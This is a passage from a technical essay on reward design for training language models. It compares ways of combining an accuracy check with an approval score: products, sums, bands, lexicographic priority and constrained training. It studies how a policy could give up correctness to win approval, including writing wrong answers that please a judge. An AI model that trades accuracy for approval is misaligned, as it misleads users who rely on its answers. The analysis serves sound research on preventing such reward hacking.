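Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, the paper that introduced VARL, argue that the product naturally prioritizes correctness and so needs no weighting coefficient. That holds for single answers. Between policies, the product does have a weight, which becomes visible after taking logarithms:

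ln(q·m) = ln q + ln m

Accuracy and approval count equally. A designer can change this by raising approval to a power. If all correct answers in the example have the same approval score, the reward a·p^0.1 gives the dense style 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86 and the friendly style 0.60, so the more accurate style gets the higher reward.

A reward that lets a policy trade accuracy for approval doesn't always lead it to do so. In VARL's bug-fixing experiment, rewarding the product led to about the same accuracy as rewarding the check alone. Small edits were probably about as likely to work as complete rewrites, so choosing one over the other would have had little effect on accuracy.

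### How much accuracy approval can outweigh

Giving every right answer a guaranteed base reward limits the trade. Under a·(1 + λp), the average reward is q(1 + λm). The worst case sets a policy with accuracy q₁ and no approval against one with accuracy q₂ and full approval. The second policy wins if:

q₂(1 + λ) > q₁

Approval can therefore outweigh a relative accuracy loss of up to λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, this is 9.1%, so a policy with 90% accuracy can score lower than a less accurate one only if the latter's accuracy is above about 81.8%.

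Lowering the reward for wrong answers has the same effect. If right answers earn their approval score and wrong ones earn a floor f, the average reward is f + q(m − f), where q is the share of answers that are right and m is their average approval. Accuracy is still multiplied by approval, but approval is now measured from the floor. If approval runs from 0 to 1, a floor of 0 puts no limit on the loss of accuracy that higher approval can outweigh. A floor of −9 limits that loss to 10% of q, because m − f then runs only from 9 to 10.

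Under the sum a + λp, the average reward is q + λP, where P is the mean approval of all answers, right and wrong. P can rise by at most 1, so higher approval can outweigh a drop in accuracy of up to λ, or 10 percentage points when λ = 0.1. That is close to the limit under a·(1 + 0.1p) for a policy that is right 90% of the time, but a policy that is right 20% of the time could lose half of its right answers. Unlike a·(1 + λp), the sum also rewards wrong answers for being liked.

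Bands trade off in the same way. If both bands have width w and the gap between them is g, approval can outweigh an absolute loss of:

w / (g + w)

With the reward 0.6a + 0.4p, the bands for wrong and right answers are each 0.4 wide with a gap of 0.2 between them, so higher approval can offset an accuracy loss of up to 67 percentage points. For example, a policy with 90% accuracy and a mean approval of 0.3 earns 0.66, while one with 60% accuracy and a mean approval of 0.9 earns 0.72. The Qwen2.5-Math reward always ranks right answers above wrong ones, but it has almost no gap between the bands, so its limit is close to 100 points.

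The table compares these limits. The last column gives the accuracy at which the two policies tie in a more ordinary case, where mean approval rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

| Reward | Largest loss approval can outweigh | Lowest rival to a 90% policy | Lowest rival to a 30% policy | Tie with a 90% policy after the ordinary rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a·p | No limit | 0% | 0% | 77.1% |
| a·(1 + p) | 50% of accuracy | 45.0% | 15.0% | 84.7% |
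| a·(1 + 0.1p) | 9.1% of accuracy | 81.8% | 27.3% | 89.2% |
| a + 0.1p | 10 points | 80.0% | 20.0% | 89.0% |
| 0.6a + 0.4p | 67 points | 23.3% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 100 points | 0% | 0% | 80.0% |

The worst case is less likely for Qwen2.5-Math than the formula suggests. Yang and colleagues trained their reward model to recognize right answers, so a policy that is often wrong should rarely get high scores. A score based on human approval would offer less protection.

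HERO scales scores within each group, so a policy's average reward wouldn't change if approval rose equally for all its answers. For HERO, the formula instead describes the incentive for one answer in a group. Tao and colleagues tested band widths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. At those widths, moving an answer from the bottom of a band to the top is worth as much as raising its chance of passing the check by 10, 20 and 40 percentage points, respectively.

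HERO's prompt weights are the second way it departs from putting accuracy first. The weights range from 0.5 to 2, so a right answer to one prompt can count four times as much as a right answer to another. If the algorithm's rescaling doesn't cancel these weights, a policy can earn more reward from fewer right answers when those answers are to more heavily weighted prompts.

### Why no single number gives strict priority

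Reducing λ shrinks the trade but never removes it. Expected utility theory, the theory of choices between gambles, explains why. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that the average of a single score can reproduce a person's preferences between gambles exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms. A policy is a gamble because its answers are right or wrong with some probability, and its average reward is an average score.

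Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that a strict priority breaks the continuity axiom. Under that axiom, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good to that person as B.

Take three policies:

- A is right 81% of the time and has a mean approval of 0.2.
- B is right 80% of the time and has a mean approval of 0.9.
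- C is right 80% of the time and has a mean approval of 0.2.

Lexical priority ranks A first, B second and C third. A mixture that uses A on a random share t of prompts and C on the rest beats B for any t above zero, however small, because it is right more than 80% of the time. When t is zero, the mixture is just C and loses to B, so no value of t produces a tie.

An average reward can't jump like this. Under a + 0.01p, the policies earn 0.812, 0.809 and 0.802. As t rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's reward rises steadily from 0.802 to 0.812 and equals B's at t = 0.7. At t = 0.5, the mixture is right 80.5% of the time but earns only 0.807, so B gets a higher reward despite being less accurate. With a smaller weight on p, the tie moves closer to t = 0 but never reaches it.

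No function, whether an average or something more complicated, can combine continuous accuracy and approval scores into a single number that always ranks by accuracy first and uses approval only to break ties. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, recounts that the economist Gérard Debreu proved this in 1954 for lexicographic rankings of continuous quantities in general.

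The proof is by contradiction. If such a function existed, then at each level of accuracy it would give a policy with full approval a higher number than one with none, so each level would take up an interval on the number line. The interval for a higher level would lie entirely above the interval for a lower one, as with 80.1% and 80%, so no two would overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains. Fractions can be put in a numbered list, so the levels of accuracy could be listed too. But the levels between 0 and 1 can't all be put in a numbered list, so the function can't exist.

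If accuracy could take only values that fit in a numbered list, such as fractions, Debreu's argument wouldn't apply and a suitable function would exist. That function still couldn't be an average reward, because the mixture of A and C would cause the same problem.

### When a small enough weight works

With a finite set of policies, the reward a + λp always puts accuracy first if λ is positive and small enough. Let δ be the smallest difference in accuracy between any two policies that aren't tied. Approval can change the difference in reward between two policies by at most λ, so any positive λ below δ preserves the accuracy order and lets approval break ties.

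Suppose a developer has saved ten versions of a model and tested each once on the same 1,000 problems. Any two versions with different measured accuracies differ by at least 0.1 percentage points, so any weight on approval below 0.001 gives accuracy lexical priority. The developer could also just sort the versions by accuracy and then by approval.

Training adjusts a model's probabilities in small steps, so accuracy can change by much less than 0.1 percentage points. With λ = 0.001, a policy that is right 80.05% of the time with a mean approval of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.8007, while a less accurate policy that is right 80% of the time with a mean approval of 0.9 gets 0.8009. A smaller λ would rank these two correctly but could still misrank policies whose accuracies are closer together.

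Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the set of possible models is finite, and some weight on approval is small enough to put accuracy first across all of them. But that weight would be far too small to affect training.

### Comparing two numbers in order

A designer can instead score accuracy and approval separately, and compare approval only when accuracy is tied. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except continuity can always be represented by a list of numbers in which each later number only breaks ties among the earlier ones, though the list may need more than two numbers.

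Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps and collects rewards. They study a case with one infinitely bad outcome, where any increase in its probability is worse than any loss of ordinary reward. Their example is a critical safety failure, but the same mathematics applies to a wrong answer.

A right answer with approval p then gets the pair (0, p), and a wrong answer gets (−1, 0). Averaged over a policy's answers, this gives:

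(q − 1, q·m)

The second number is the average of the product reward, which now only breaks ties. The dense style from the earlier example scores (−0.1, 0.54) and the friendly style scores (−0.4, 0.60), so the dense style wins on the first number. All wrong answers stay tied, as they do under a gate.

The theory also shows how to credit steps within an answer, by weighting the approval each step earns by the probability that the answer ends correctly. If a step earns r and the answer has probability c of ending correctly, the step adds c·r to the second number. For example, a clear step worth 0.5 in an answer with an 80% chance of being right adds 0.4.

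Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, some non-random policy is best from every starting point, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. They don't offer a new training algorithm, and they note that strict priorities suit only goals that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice.

### Training with ranked rewards

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents two kinds of training algorithm. One kind predicts each reward for every available action, discards actions whose predicted first reward is more than a tolerance τ below the best, and then picks from the rest by the second reward.

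Suppose three ways of continuing an answer have predicted accuracies of 90%, 89% and 70%, and predicted approval scores of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0, respectively. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the method discards the 70% option and picks the 89% option because it has the higher approval score of the remaining two. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, it picks the 90% option.

The proof that this method reaches the right policy holds only if the method tries every action in every situation infinitely often and the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. A developer usually can't know that difference in advance. With a larger tolerance, losses can build up over many steps. The loss of the first reward is guaranteed to be at most τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the tolerance and γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay.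 With τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.1, a hundred times the tolerance.

The other kind of algorithm is closer to how developers train language models, and one version uses PPO. It first raises accuracy until it levels off at some value k. It then trains the policy to maximize:

approval + w·(accuracy − k + τ)

The weight w rises whenever accuracy falls more than τ below k, and otherwise shrinks toward zero. If accuracy levels off at 80% and the tolerance is one point, w grows while accuracy is below 79%. The reward is still a weighted sum at any moment, but the weight isn't fixed in advance, so it can grow as large as necessary, and the developer doesn't need to know what accuracy the model can reach.

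The guarantees are weaker than the term "strict priority" suggests. They apply only to the end result of training, so accuracy may dip along the way. For some versions, k may be only a local peak, and the method would then protect a level of accuracy that further exploration could have improved. The guarantee for the PPO version assumes two-layer neural networks, which are far simpler than language models.

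Accuracy is also hard to measure precisely. In a batch of 512 answers from a policy that is right 80% of the time, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 1.8 percentage points. A tolerance of one point is smaller than this noise, so the algorithm would have to average over many batches before changing w.

Skalse and colleagues tested their methods on three simulated control tasks, with safety ranked above reward:

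- In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the action-predicting method earned the most reward of the methods that learned to stay fairly safe. The two methods that adjust w avoided unsafe positions more aggressively and earned less.
- In a grid with unsafe squares, the action-predicting method was the safest of all but earned no reward. The other two were about as safe as most rival methods and earned the most.
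- In a task of driving through a busy intersection, every method crashed about as often as an agent acting at random. The ranked methods still learned to earn more of the second reward.

Skalse and colleagues describe the intersection result as failing gracefully. The failure would be less graceful if accuracy were the first reward and approval the second, because a policy that couldn't learn to solve the problems would learn to write wrong answers that win approval. Using the product a·p as the second reward would prevent this, because wrong answers would earn nothing from either reward.

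Kim and Lee trained one model to solve problems and another, the translator, to explain the solutions. This design preserves accuracy rather than maximizing it, because the translator gets the same penalty for fixing a mistake as for introducing one.

### Setting a minimum accuracy

Constrained training maximizes approval among policies that reach a minimum accuracy. The developer has to choose the minimum, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose three policies are available:

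| Policy | Accuracy | Mean approval |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 0.5 |
| Balanced | 90% | 0.8 |
| Popular | 85% | 0.9 |

A minimum accuracy of 95% selects the careful policy, 90% the balanced one and 85% the popular one. No policy meets a minimum of 97%. Accuracy above the minimum does not increase the reward, whereas lexical priority would always select the careful policy.

The best constrained policy may also have to act at random. If only the careful and popular policies exist and the minimum accuracy is 90%, the best solution uses each on a randomly chosen half of the prompts. This gives exactly 90% accuracy and a mean approval of 0.7, but chance decides which users get the less accurate answers.

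Shakerinava and colleagues compare the approaches on a route-planning problem in which the shortest path crosses a danger zone. Adding a penalty for risk or a constraint that allows some risk leads to a path through part of the zone. Ranking safety first or adding a constraint that allows no risk leads to a longer path that avoids the zone. The equivalent of allowing no risk would be requiring 100% accuracy, which few policies could meet. A developer who wants the most accurate policy must first find out how accurate the model can become, which the algorithm by Skalse and colleagues does during training.

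### The case against strict priority

Strict priority for accuracy may not be worth having. It would rank a policy whose answers are right 90.01% of the time but impossible to read above one whose answers are right 90% of the time and clear. Similarly, the safest method in the grid experiment never earned any reward.

Choosing between accuracy and readability can be hard even when the difference in accuracy is large. In OpenAI's prover-verifier study, putting accuracy strictly first would mean choosing the hard-to-follow model over the readable one, which was about 20 points less accurate. That makes sense if a user needs only the final number, but is harder to defend if someone has to check the reasoning before acting on it.

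Strict priority also treats measurement noise as a real difference in accuracy. On a test of 1,000 problems, a policy with 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Two equally accurate policies will rarely get exactly the same score, so the choice between them would usually be random, and approval would almost never matter.

A tolerance solves this problem but needs a fixed reference point. Suppose a developer treats policies within one percentage point of each other as tied on accuracy and chooses between them by approval. A policy with 89.2% accuracy can then replace a less popular one with 90%, and an even more popular one with 88.4% can replace that. Yet the 90% policy beats the 88.4% one in a direct comparison, so the preferences are circular, and a series of small steps could lower accuracy without limit. Skalse and colleagues avoid this by measuring the tolerance from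 the best accuracy reached, not from the previous policy.

A small fixed weight on approval is a simpler compromise. A developer who would give up at most one right answer in 100 for the largest possible gain in approval can use a + 0.01p, where a is accuracy and p is approval, or a·(1 + 0.01p) to avoid rewarding wrong answers. The weight sets this limit for average rewards, but rescaling rewards within groups can make approval count for much more during training.

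### The designs side by side

In the table, "right first" means that every answer that passes the check earns a higher reward than every answer that fails it. The policies column gives the largest drop in accuracy, or in whatever the check measures, that a gain in the second score can outweigh.

| Design | What is checked | Combining rule | Order over answers | Order over policies | Rejected answers |
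|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Safety | Safety score if the prompt is tagged or the score is below 0.15, otherwise helpfulness | A flagged answer can beat a safe one | No fixed limit on untagged prompts | Keep their low safety score |
| OpenAI's rule-based rewards | Compliance with a content policy | Sum with an unlimited helpfulness score | An unsafe answer can beat a safe one | No limit | Keep their full helpfulness score |
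| GPT-5's reward in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* | Safety, graded | Product | A borderline answer can beat a safe one | No limit | Severe violations earn 0 |
| Minimum in *Multi-Reward Hacking* | Final answer | Lower of two yes/no scores | A right answer can tie with a wrong one | No limit | Earn 0 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating, λ = 1 | Final answer | a·(1 + p)/2 | Right first | Half of accuracy | Earn 0 |
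| Gated reward by Kirchner and colleagues | Final answer | Judge's score if right, −2 if wrong | Right first if scores stay above −2 | No fixed limit | Earn −2 |
| Signed reward by Kirchner and colleagues | Final answer | Sign depends on correctness if the score is above average, otherwise −1 | A wrong answer can beat a right one | No fixed limit | Lose more for being more convincing, if above average |
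| Translator by Kim and Lee | Match with the solver's answer | Judge's score counts only if the answer is unchanged | A faithful version never loses to a changed one but can tie | Solver's training sets accuracy first | Changed answers earn −2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math by Yang and colleagues | Final answer | Sum with a squeezed score | Right first | 100 points | Ranked by the reward model |
| HERO by Tao and colleagues | Final answer | Bands | Right first if α + β is below 1 | 10 points for fixed bands of width 0.1 | Ranked by the reward model |
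| VARL by Damani and colleagues | Unit tests or another check | Product | Right first | No limit | Earn 0 |
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | Share of claims supported | Sum with detail and a judge's preference | A less precise answer can win | About 10 points of precision for preference, more for detail | No cutoff, so all earn partial credit |
| *From Refuse to Richness* | Support for every factual sentence | Sum with coverage and a judge's preference | A supported answer never loses but can tie | 100 points | Ranked by coverage and preference |
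| Ranked PPO by Skalse and colleagues | Any first-priority reward | Weight adjusts during training | No fixed order | The chosen tolerance, if training converges | Depends on the second reward |
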